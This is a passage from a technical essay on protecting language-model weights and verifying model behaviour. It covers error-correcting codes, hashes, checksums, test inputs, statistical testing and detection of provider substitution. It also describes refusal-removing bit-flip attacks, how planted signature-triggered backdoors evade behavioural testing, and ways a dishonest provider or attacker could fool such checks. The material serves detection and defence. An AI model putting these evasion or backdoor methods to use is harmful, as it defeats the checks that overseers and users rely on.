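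In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method called weight nulling, which avoids the extra storage by using the lowest bit of each weight as the parity bit. If the parity is wrong, the method sets the weight to zero. This is usually harmless, but zeroing a super weight would break the model.

An error-correcting code uses several parity bits that cover overlapping groups, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit. Richard Hamming published this method in 1950. A small version protects four data bits with three check bits, which sit in positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word:

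- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The first four exponent bits of the example weight are 0111. They go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits make the number of 1s in each group even. The table shows the word before and after the top exponent bit flips.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
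| Type | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Original word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the flip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Checks 1 and 2 now each count three 1s and fail, while check 4 counts four and passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 1 + 2 = 3, the position of the flipped bit. The memory controller flips it back, which restores the weight from 5 × 10^36 to 0.015625. A flipped check bit can be corrected the same way, because it makes only its own check fail.

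This small code cannot correct two flips. If position 5 flips as well, checks 2 and 4 fail. Their sum is 6, so the controller flips the bit at position 6, which was correct. Adding a parity bit that covers the whole word prevents this. After two flips, the total number of 1s is still even although some checks fail, so the controller reports an error and doesn't change any bits.

Server memory commonly uses a larger version, with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, or four BF16 weights. It corrects one flip, detects two and adds 12.5% to the storage. But three flips can look like one, and the decoder then flips a correct bit and adds another error, as *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) points out. That paper also tests a version that protects only the top bit of each INT8 weight and adds 1.6% to the storage.

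GPU memory has less room for check bits. Ko and colleagues report 16 for every 256 data bits. The usual code corrects one flip, detects any two and detects about 99.6% of larger errors. The 16 checks can fail in 65,536 patterns, and 272 of these point to a single flipped bit, so a large random error has about a 0.4% chance of looking like a single flip. Memory errors that the hardware could detect but not correct interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours on average.

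An error-correcting code corrects a flip that changes a weight to 0.25 just as reliably as one that changes it to 5 × 10^36. It can't protect against arithmetic errors, which occur after the correct weight has been read from memory.

### Scrubbing

The usual codes can repair a word only if it contains a single flip. If nothing reads the word for months, a second flip may occur before the first is corrected. Many memory systems therefore scrub their memory by regularly reading every word, correcting any flip and writing the right value back.

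Suppose that each bit flips with probability p between two scrubs. A 72-bit word has 72 × 71/2 = 2,556 pairs of bits, so for small p

chance of two flips in the same word ≈ 2,556 × p²

A model with 70 billion BF16 weights fills 17.5 billion such words. If one bit in a billion flips each day, about 1,260 bits flip daily. With daily scrubbing, a double flip occurs somewhere in the model about once in 60 years. With one scrub a year, each bit is 365 times as likely to flip between scrubs, and about six words a year end up with two flips.

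This calculation assumes that flips are independent, but a single fault can flip several neighbouring bits at once, and frequent scrubbing doesn't prevent that. Designers reduce the risk by spreading neighbouring bits over different words. Scrubbing also can't repair a permanently broken memory cell, which may return the wrong value again as soon as the controller rewrites it.

### Check bits inside the weights

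Some researchers avoid extra storage by writing the check bits into the weights themselves. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, protect the top few bits of the weights in the layers most sensitive to flips and store the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers. In tests on image classifiers and language models, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal even when 12% of the exposed bits flipped.

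Those tests assume that the layers holding the check bits stay undamaged. In the stronger version of the code, each group has 48 data bits and 88 check bits, and the decoder can correct up to 12 flips. When 12% of the data bits flip, a group has about six flips on average. If the check bits flipped at the same rate, the group would have about 16, and the repair would usually fail.

Weights with few bits also have little room for check bits. *SILK* (2026) reports that putting the check bits in fixed positions raised the perplexity of TinyLlama, a small language model, by 29.5% on average. Choosing the positions carefully and adjusting later weights to compensate reduced the increase to 0.07%.

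### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. According to the US standards agency NIST, any change to the data will "with a very high probability" produce a different hash. Random damage has about a one in 10^77 chance of leaving a SHA-256 hash unchanged. A hash can therefore be used to detect flips that keep a weight at a normal size, as well as groups of flips too large for an error-correcting code.

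The hash takes up only 32 bytes, but checking it means reading the whole file. At two gigabytes a second, reading a 140-gigabyte model takes 70 seconds.

A hash mismatch doesn't show which bit changed or whether the change matters. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of one weight alters the hash as completely as replacing the whole model. An operator can narrow down the location by hashing the file in pieces. With one hash per megabyte, the list of hashes for this model is about 4.5 megabytes, and a mismatch identifies the megabyte to replace.

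The hash also stops matching after legitimate changes, such as fine-tuning or rounding the weights to 4 bits. Whoever makes the new version has to publish a new hash, which can confirm only that later copies are identical to that version. If rounding has weakened the model's refusals, copies of the weakened model will still pass the check.

A hash is useful only if its source can be trusted, because someone who replaces a file may be able to replace its hash too. A digital signature prevents this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for listing the hashes of all of a model's files and signing the list once. Nvidia uses this standard for models it publishes.

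Google (2025) recommends verifying the signature before every use of a model, including further training. It also notes that the signature's guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. If a hardware error changed the weights during training, the developer will have signed the damaged version.

Checking a file before loading it also can't detect flips that occur afterwards in GPU memory. The operator has to rehash the loaded weights periodically to find those. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a similar check for the numbers that attention saves and reuses. The software hashes them when it saves them and again at each reuse, and recomputes them if the hashes differ. Weights can't be recomputed this way, so repairing them requires stored repair data or a reference copy.

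A hash of the weights can't detect arithmetic errors made while the model runs. If the stored hash itself is damaged, the check raises a false alarm, which is inconvenient but doesn't hide damage to the weights. A faulty checking program is more dangerous because it might report a match every time.

### Limits on values

Checks during operation can work without the original bits. The one that needs the least computation is a limit on the size of weights or activations, which takes one comparison per number. A limit of 2 on the weights would catch a weight that had changed to 5 × 10^36, but not one that had changed to 0.25. It would also miss the flips in SBFA, which kept every weight within its layer's normal range. The INT8 format already limits the size of weights, so an extra limit adds little. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, limits based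 on training statistics performed no better than simple clipping.

Ko and colleagues propose combining limits with an error-correcting code. Their method divides the possible values into a few ranges and uses the GPU's 16 check bits to protect each value's range instead of its exact bits. If a value is in the wrong range, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from the right one. This can repair up to 64 flipped bits in a 256-bit block if they fall within two aligned groups of 32 bits. The protected Llama-3.2-1B kept working well with one bit in a million flipped, although a single flip in a critical position could ruin the unprotected model.

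The repair is only approximate. In one example set of ranges for BF16, all sizes below 2 share a range with a typical value of 0.5. If a weight of 0.0156 became enormous, the repair would set it to 0.5, which is 32 times its original value. The repair would not correct a flip from 0.0156 to 0.25. Finer ranges would reduce both problems but need more of the check bits.

Some limits follow from the mathematics of the model. In one step of attention, the model subtracts the largest of n scores from all of them and takes the exponential of each result. Each exponential is between 0 and 1, and the largest is exactly 1, so their sum must lie between 1 and n. *FT-Transformer* (2025) describes a system that recomputes the sum if it falls outside this range. This catches some arithmetic errors, but a wrong weight can produce wrong scores and still leave the sum within the range.

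### Checksums on matrix multiplication

A checksum can test a whole matrix multiplication, in which a layer multiplies its activations by a table of weights. Suppose that the activations are 2 and 3 and that the layer has these weights:

| Activation | Weight for output 1 | Weight for output 2 | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The outputs are 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14, for a total of 31. Multiplying the activations by the row sums gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 7, which is also 31. If a faulty circuit computes 15 instead of 14, the totals disagree.

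A checksum detects a damaged weight only if the program calculated the row sums before the damage. Suppose the 4 has changed to a 6 in memory. The outputs are then 17 and 18, which total 35. Row sums calculated from the damaged table are 7 and 7, which also give 35, so the check passes. Row sums saved before the damage still give 31 and reveal the error, but they have to be protected too.

In BF16, rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured these differences in 20,000 multiplications and set the tolerance so that the expected rate was one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped single bits in the results, 200 times for each group of bits.

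| Flipped bit | Flips detected |
|---|---|
| Sign | 78% |
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% |
| Lowest three mantissa bits | 0% |

The checksum detected 76% of all exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting data. The analysis program also had a bug that made the check seem to miss some of the largest errors. The program tested whether each difference was above the tolerance, but the test returned false when the difference was not a finite number. An operator whose program had this bug would miss the faults that should be easiest to find.

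Errors from faulty chips can be harder to detect than artificial bit flips. Khosla reports that when Ma and colleagues tried a checksum on their 15 faulty machines, it failed to detect the errors on 14. Ma and colleagues thought the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding errors.

In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared checksums with a cheaper limit on each output. If |x| and |w| are the lengths of the lists of activations and weights behind an output y, then

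|y| ≤ |x| × |w|

Checksums added about 6 to 13% to the running time, and the limit added less than 5%. In four ordinary language models, the limit was 99% as good as a checksum at detecting flips in the outputs. In the layer that assigns tokens to experts in a mixture-of-experts model, it was only 55% as good, because the checksum also detected many smaller errors there. Neither test covered damaged weights. If the program calculates |w| from the current weights, the result of correctly multiplying by a damaged weight always stays within the limit, apart from rounding.

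Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead of checksums by using them only where errors do the most harm, including the down-projection. Checksums on about 31% of the matrix computation prevented 80 to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults. In another test, they computed the first token of each reply twice and compared the results. This caught 82% of the harmful calculation errors and delayed the first token by 3.4%. But both calculations use the same stored weights, so a damaged weight would normally produce the same wrong token twice.

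### A fixed test input

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the model by running a fixed text through it after each prompt, before the user receives the reply. It compares the last layer's output with the undamaged model's output, which takes less than a kilobyte to store.

The tests covered ten models, with 500,000 random single-bit flips in each. With a test text of 200 tokens, the method detected between 91.1% of the flips (in Llama 2 13B) and 99.8% (in Phi 4 mini), and it increased the running time by 1.0% to 7.7%. The abstract reports a detection rate of more than 94%, but only five of the ten models reached that rate with 200 tokens. With longer texts, the method detects more flips but takes more time, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B in BF16 show.

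| Tokens in the test text | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 17.0% |

Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits, and they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Flips this small are probably almost always harmless. Tahmasivand and colleagues also detected every set of 5 to 25 flips in their tests of two attacks that remove refusal, including PRISONBREAK, so the method can also find flips that target a model's values.

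A fixed text might not use every part of a network, especially if the network is a mixture-of-experts model. The test would then miss damage to any expert that receives none of the text's tokens. An attacker who knew the text could also look for bit flips that don't affect the model's response to it.

The test can reveal a permanent fault in a chip's arithmetic, but not a brief error that corrupts a reply and ends before the test runs. An undamaged model will fail the test if the stored reference output is damaged. It might also fail after a change of chip or software, which can alter the rounding. The operator would need to record a new reference output after such a change.

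When the test fails, the program first clears the cache, a small temporary memory, in case the error is there. If that doesn't help, it compares each layer's output with a stored one to find the damaged layer, then narrows the search to particular weights. It recovers their values from further stored outputs. If only the weight w_k is wrong, and the layer originally gave the output y for the test inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

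w_k = (y − the sum of all the other xᵢwᵢ) / x_k

Each additional wrong weight requires another equation, and the program stores enough equations to repair up to 50 weights per layer. It treats the bits of each weight as a whole number, so rounding doesn't affect the result. The repair data take up 1.9 to 5% as much memory as the model, and the repair is over 100 times faster than reloading the model. If the repair data are damaged, the solution will be wrong, so the operator should run the test again after each repair.

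### Finding the damaged block

An operator with no clean copy and no stored outputs can still look for a block that behaves strangely. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, multiply the adjustment that each block makes to the running list by a factor α:

new list = old list + α × adjustment

The method scales the output of one block at a time by a factor α between 0.6 and 1.4 and measures the loss on a few hundred MMLU questions. Scaling a healthy block barely changes the loss. In a damaged block, the loss rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when it is below 1, because the model does better with less of that block's output. The method identified the damaged block in all eight reported tests with a single damaged block, four each in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. It flagged no blocks in an undamaged 3B model.

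Setting α to 0 for the damaged block removes its contribution and restores much of the model's ability.

| Model | MMLU accuracy before the flip | After the flip | With the block's contribution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

These flips were chosen to be damaging, which makes the faulty block easy to spot. A flip that weakened refusal without affecting answers to exam questions would hardly change the loss, so the method would probably miss it. Karamat and colleagues did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests after losing a block.

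### Repair from a reference copy

With a clean copy, Karamat and colleagues could restore the original accuracy in every case. They ran the clean and damaged models on the same inputs and looked for the first block where the activations differed. Within that block they compared hashes of the tables of weights, then compared individual weights only where the hashes differed. For a model with 16 blocks, this reduces the comparisons from about 1.9 billion to 17 million. A very small error might not change the activations enough to start the search, but hashing all the weights would find it.

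An exact repair also restores untested behavior, including any trained-in values, to its state when the copy was made. But the reference copy can be damaged too, and comparing it with the running model does not show which one has changed. The operator can verify the copy's signature before using it, or keep more copies and take a majority vote. The operator should also recheck the repaired weights after a period of use, because a permanently faulty memory chip can corrupt them again.

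## Checking the model's behaviour

Rounding and retraining are meant to change a model's weights, so comparing hashes can't show whether the model still behaves as it should. People who use a model over the internet can't hash its weights, because the weights are on someone else's machine and they see only the replies. In both cases, checking the model's behaviour requires running it on inputs and examining the outputs.

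### How many tests it takes

Suppose that a change makes a model fail on a share p of inputs. If the tests are a random sample of those inputs, the chance that n tests all miss the failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To detect the failure with 95% probability, this has to fall to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

A failure on 1% of inputs takes about 300 tests to find, and a failure on one input in a million takes about 3 million. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but a service with 10 million requests a day could still have up to 10,000 failures daily.

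Targeted tests need far smaller samples than random ones. If one request in a thousand asks for medical advice and a change spoils a tenth of those replies, a tester needs about 30,000 random requests to find the problem, but only about 30 if they are all medical. However, the tester must already suspect that medical replies are affected to choose that sample.

The rule also assumes that the undamaged model never fails in the same way. If it already fails on 4% of inputs, a single failure doesn't show that the model is damaged. Detecting a rise from this known rate to 5% takes about 3,200 tests for an 80% chance of success, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

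### Giving both models the same prompts

A tester can reduce these numbers by giving the original and the changed model the same prompts. The clearest shift that Kaya found was in a 4-bit Llama model, which complied with fewer adversarial prompts than the original. The 400 prompts divide as follows.

| | 4-bit copy complied | 4-bit copy did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
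| Original did not | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 67 prompts on which the two models differed. If rounding had no overall effect, the split would behave like 67 coin tosses, with an expected count of 33.5 in each direction and a standard deviation of √67/2, or 4.1. The actual count of 54 is five standard deviations above that expected count. With no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would have an exact probability of about 4.5 in 10 million.

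Now suppose the tester had given each model its own random set of 400 prompts and found the same rates, 45% and 35%. The difference would be only three standard errors, because chance differences between the two sets of prompts add noise. Reaching five standard errors would take almost three times as many prompts.

The saving depends on how many verdicts change. Let c be the share of prompts on which the models differ, r the overall compliance rate and δ the shift in that rate. For an 80% chance of detection, the number of prompts is roughly

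paired: 7.8 × c/δ²

separate: 7.8 × 2r(1 − r)/δ² for each model

If the compliance rate is 40% and 10% of verdicts change between the two models, a paired test needs about 2,000 prompts to detect a 2-percentage-point shift in compliance. An unpaired test needs about 9,400 prompts for each model.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the models behave alike, since the test may have been too small. Kaya treated a copy as equivalent to the original only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lay within 5 points of zero. McNemar's test detects only a net shift. If 30 replies changed from refusal to compliance and 30 changed back, it would show no shift, so someone should still read the replies that changed.

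### Differences between runs on sound hardware

As Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests showed, even an unchanged model on sound hardware can give different answers to the same prompt. Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, but differences remain when the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1.

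The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the number of requests. A reply therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. The replies were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

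These differences can affect test scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or almost three problems, on a set of 30 contest problems, compared with 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all the variation. Yuan and colleagues traced the variation to near-ties between the leading tokens, which in one case had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

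Refusals also vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, five times each, with the software always picking the most likely token. An AI judge labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 4.9 to 12.0% of prompts got different labels across the five runs. With ordinary random sampling, 12.6 to 23.6% did.

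The judge causes some of this variation. In one comparison in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), 3 to 7 of 100 verdicts changed between runs even though the replies were identical. But the changes may largely cancel out. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0 to 4.3% of verdicts changed between runs, with very little effect on the overall rates.

A tester needs to measure how much the verdicts vary when the weights haven't changed, by running the original model twice with the same software, hardware and judge. If 4% of verdicts change between those two runs and 5% change between the original and a rounded copy, rounding may have caused few of the changes. McNemar's test allows for random changes in both directions, but it can't correct for a systematic difference, such as running the original on one type of GPU and the copy on another.

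The baseline should also use the same prompts as the real test, because consistency between runs can depend on the type of request. In Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that 89% of requests for copyrighted text got their most common label in fewer than 16 of 20 runs, while none of the requests about self-harm were that unstable.

### Which model is answering?

A company that sells access to a model can save money by rounding the weights or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to detect such changes from the text of the replies alone. The tester collects replies from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider, then counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If replies from the same source match each other more than replies from different sources do, the models probably differ. Shuffling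 replies between the two sets and repeating the count shows how large a gap chance would produce.

With 250 replies from each source to 25 prompts, the test typically detected changes such as rounding 77% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. It could also often detect fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. A positive result shows that something has changed, but the change might be harmless for the customer's purposes.

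*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test for detecting a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model. The results depended heavily on the prompts. The test flagged 42% of the copy's replies to prompts that allowed many different answers, but only 6% of those to more predictable prompts, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%. If a provider sends a tenth of its requests to the 4-bit copy, the test with the better prompts flags the copy on a share p of 0.1 × 0.42, or 4.2%, of all requests. The 3/p rule then gives about 72 requests.

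Honest providers use different sampling settings and hidden system prompts, which complicates such tests. In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies tries to distinguish these differences from model substitution. Its method scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies together, and counts the replies that are still very surprising. The company sets the alarm threshold by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

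TokenRhythm's method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it failed to detect the substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer, and requests used the provider's default settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, recalibrated to tolerate the same harmless differences, also failed to detect a 10% substitution. TokenRhythm made that comparison to promote its own method, but the result illustrates a general trade-off, since a test that accepts more harmless variation detects less harmful variation.

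Another approach is to ask the model about obscure facts near the limit of its knowledge, where even its wrong answers tend to be consistent. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, used such questions to detect all 155 substitutions they tried, with no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%.

### Token probabilities and shared random numbers

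Token probabilities can show a shrinking margin between the two most likely tokens before the text of a reply changes. An operator with both sets of weights can run the same text through both models and compare the probabilities at every position.

These comparisons need a baseline as well, and it depends on the probability itself. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures this dependence on several types of GPU. In theory, if a token has probability p, a small change δ in its score changes the probability by about

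p(1 − p) × δ

The same disturbance changes a token's probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. The text used for the check should include prompts that test the model's values, since Kaya's results show that refusals can shift while probabilities on harmless text barely change.

A remote provider can deceive a test that uses only average probabilities. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, adjusted the randomness of a 4-bit model until its average matched the original's, and detection fell almost to chance. Their own method closes this gap by having the provider and the tester share the random numbers used for sampling. Much of the software in use picks the token with the highest value of

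score + T × g

where T sets the amount of randomness and g is a random number drawn for that token. A tester who knows every g and has the right weights can calculate which token the model should have chosen.

Honest providers matched the tester's calculation on over 98% of tokens. When the tokens differ, the gap between their total scores helps show whether the cause is harmless, because harmless rounding usually changes the chosen token only when the scores are nearly tied. With 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. They needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the numbers saved by attention had been rounded to 8 bits. In one mixture-of-experts model, a small error in the randomness setting was hard to detect once they accepted two types of GPU as honest.

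This method can also find faults outside the weights. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Cryptography can prove mathematically that a provider ran the right calculation, but it is still far too slow for ordinary use. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so a 300-token reply would take about nine days.

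### Comparing activations

Activations reveal small changes sooner than tokens do, because the activations differ even when the chosen token is the same. In another version of Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider sends a short numerical summary of the activations with each token, and the tester compares it with a summary from the trusted model. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But a matching summary proves only that the right model could have processed the text. A dishonest provider could generate the text some other way, then run it through the right model to produce the summary.

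Activations might also show whether a model still recognizes danger after rounding. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (July 2026) proposed a test that reads the activations just before a reply begins. For each layer, they estimate which words the activations make more likely later in the reply, and count how many of the top 100 are on a list of words about risk, illegality and refusal. They compare the counts for 313 harmful prompts with those for 320 harmless prompts that sound alarming. The recognition score is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no recognition and 1 means perfect separation.

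The table compares this score with the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply, as judged by a separate grading model.

| Model | Recognition, BF16 | Recognition, 4-bit | Harmful replies, BF16 | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
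| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

The score correctly identified the model whose refusal direction had been removed. At 8 bits, no model's score changed by more than 0.011. But the score predicted the effects of 4-bit rounding poorly. Recognition fell most in Qwen3-1.7B, yet that model gave slightly fewer harmful replies. None of the six models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits than in BF16. Even so, Prosvirnin and colleagues, who also counted words that signal willingness to comply, concluded that a rise in these words on harmful prompts is the main weakness of rounded models.

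The behavioural measure is also flawed. The model with extra safety training tends to call a request illegal and then suggest an alternative, and the grader often marked such responses as harmful. The activations may be the better evidence in those cases. Prosvirnin and colleagues regard their test as a screen before behavioural testing and say that passing it "is not a safety certification".

In the panda experiment described earlier, Masud and Shefa also measured the direction that training had created in the activations. It kept over 93% of its original strength under both one 4-bit rounding method and random noise of the same size. Yet the rounding raised the probability of answering "panda" by up to 16 points, and the noise lowered it by 1 to 22 points. Together with Kaya's finding about the refusal direction, these results mean that we can't establish how a model will behave from whether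 its activations changed, though a change is a reason to run more tests.

### Changes that queries cannot find

Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger because p is tiny. If a backdoor responds to one particular 20-digit number, each random 20-digit number has a one in 10^20 chance of setting it off, so the 3/p rule gives 3 × 10^20 tests. A more targeted search might need fewer, for example by using clues in the model's outputs.

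Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test of the model's behaviour. In their method, a hidden part of the network checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the output if it does. Someone with the secret key can slightly alter almost any input to trigger the backdoor. Without the key, finding a single input on which the altered and original models disagree would be as hard as forging a signature, even for a tester who can query both models.

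The proof concerns classifiers and depends on the standard assumption that nobody can feasibly forge the signatures. It applies only to testers who are limited to querying the models. A tester with both sets of weights could compare them and see that they differ.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for certain simple types of network, again under cryptographic assumptions. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor that no practical method can detect, even with the full weights and training data. The network contains the backdoor from the start, so there is no clean original to compare it with. Researchers do not know whether this is possible for large language models trained in the usual way.

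Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger alters an input. These results concern deliberate sabotage rather than random damage.

### What a reference copy adds

A tester who has an intact reference copy of the model can run a large set of ordinary requests through both and have people read only the replies that differ in substance. The tester then doesn't need to know the right answer to every prompt, which is especially useful when testing the model's values. The copy also provides the baseline for harmless variation and the trusted weights that Karvonen and colleagues' method requires.

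If a model was rounded by a method that involves no randomness, an operator can check it by rounding the reference copy again with the same software and settings and comparing hashes. A match shows that nothing except the rounding changed the model. Behavioural tests are then needed only to find out whether the rounding itself did harm, and one set of results covers every identical copy.

Customers of a closed model usually can't compare its weights, but they can instead use Gao and colleagues' test to compare saved replies with new ones. A difference would show that the service has changed since the replies were saved, but not which version the developer meant to provide.

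## Keeping learned values intact over very long times

A reference copy is useful only while it stays intact. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that future institutions could keep such copies intact for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They say institutions run by such systems could then keep pursuing the same goals, and they call this outcome lock-in.

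They argue that a digital mind can store values in much more detail than a text can. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas raised by new technology, but a stored AI, or a detailed simulation of a human brain, could answer such questions. Error correction would fix small hardware faults in the stored mind. Copies in distant places would survive local disasters, and operators could replace any lost copies. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the values.

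Worldwide catastrophes matter over a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of getting through a million years (10,000 centuries) would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. They expect AI systems to survive such disasters better than humans, because AI systems don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust blocked the sun.

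The error correction in this argument depends on two stated assumptions, that the stored numbers are discrete and that errors in different places are largely independent.

### Memory without correction

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how quickly an uncorrected memory fades. If a bit flips with probability ε in each step, the chance that it is right after s steps is

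½ + ½ × (1 − 2ε)^s

If a bit has a 10^-9 chance of flipping each hour, it has a 75% chance of being correct after about 40,000 years and a 50.000001% chance after a million years.

Digital hardware can prevent this by refreshing each bit while its value is still clear. A voltage that has drifted slightly from the level for 1 still counts as 1, and rewriting it removes the drift. An analog memory has no set of allowed values to return to, so small errors accumulate. If every hourly refresh added a random error of one millionth of a weight's size, the total error after a million years would be about 9% of the weight. Finnveden and colleagues point out that almost all AI systems already use discrete numbers, and that digital computers can imitate analog ones to any desired precision.

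### Majority voting

The simplest form of correction is to keep an odd number of copies, compare them regularly, and rewrite any bit that disagrees with the majority. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits, each copy fills two terabytes and takes about 17 minutes to read at two gigabytes a second, so hourly checks are feasible. If each bit had a 10^-9 chance of flipping per hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 16,000 bits would flip in each copy every hour.

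With three copies, the vote goes wrong if the same bit flips in two of them between checks. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × (10^-9)², or 3 × 10^-18, per bit per hour. A million years has about 8.76 × 10^9 hours, which gives

3 × 10^-18 × 1.6 × 10^13 × 8.76 × 10^9 ≈ 420,000

uncorrected errors. More copies reduce this number dramatically.

| Copies | Flips of the same bit that defeat the vote | Possible combinations | Expected uncorrected errors in a million years |
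|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 420,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.0014 |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 5 × 10^-12 |

Three copies are not enough. If the weights are in BF16, about one in sixteen of the 420,000 errors, or 26,000, would flip the top exponent bit of a weight, usually making that weight enormous. The first of these would occur after about 38 years on average. Five copies are enough only with frequent checks. Checking them once a year instead of once an hour would raise the expected number of errors from 0.0014 to about 108,000.

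Error-correcting codes need less storage than whole copies. Finnveden and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for a sufficiently long message, a fixed proportion of extra storage is enough to make the chance of error as small as desired.

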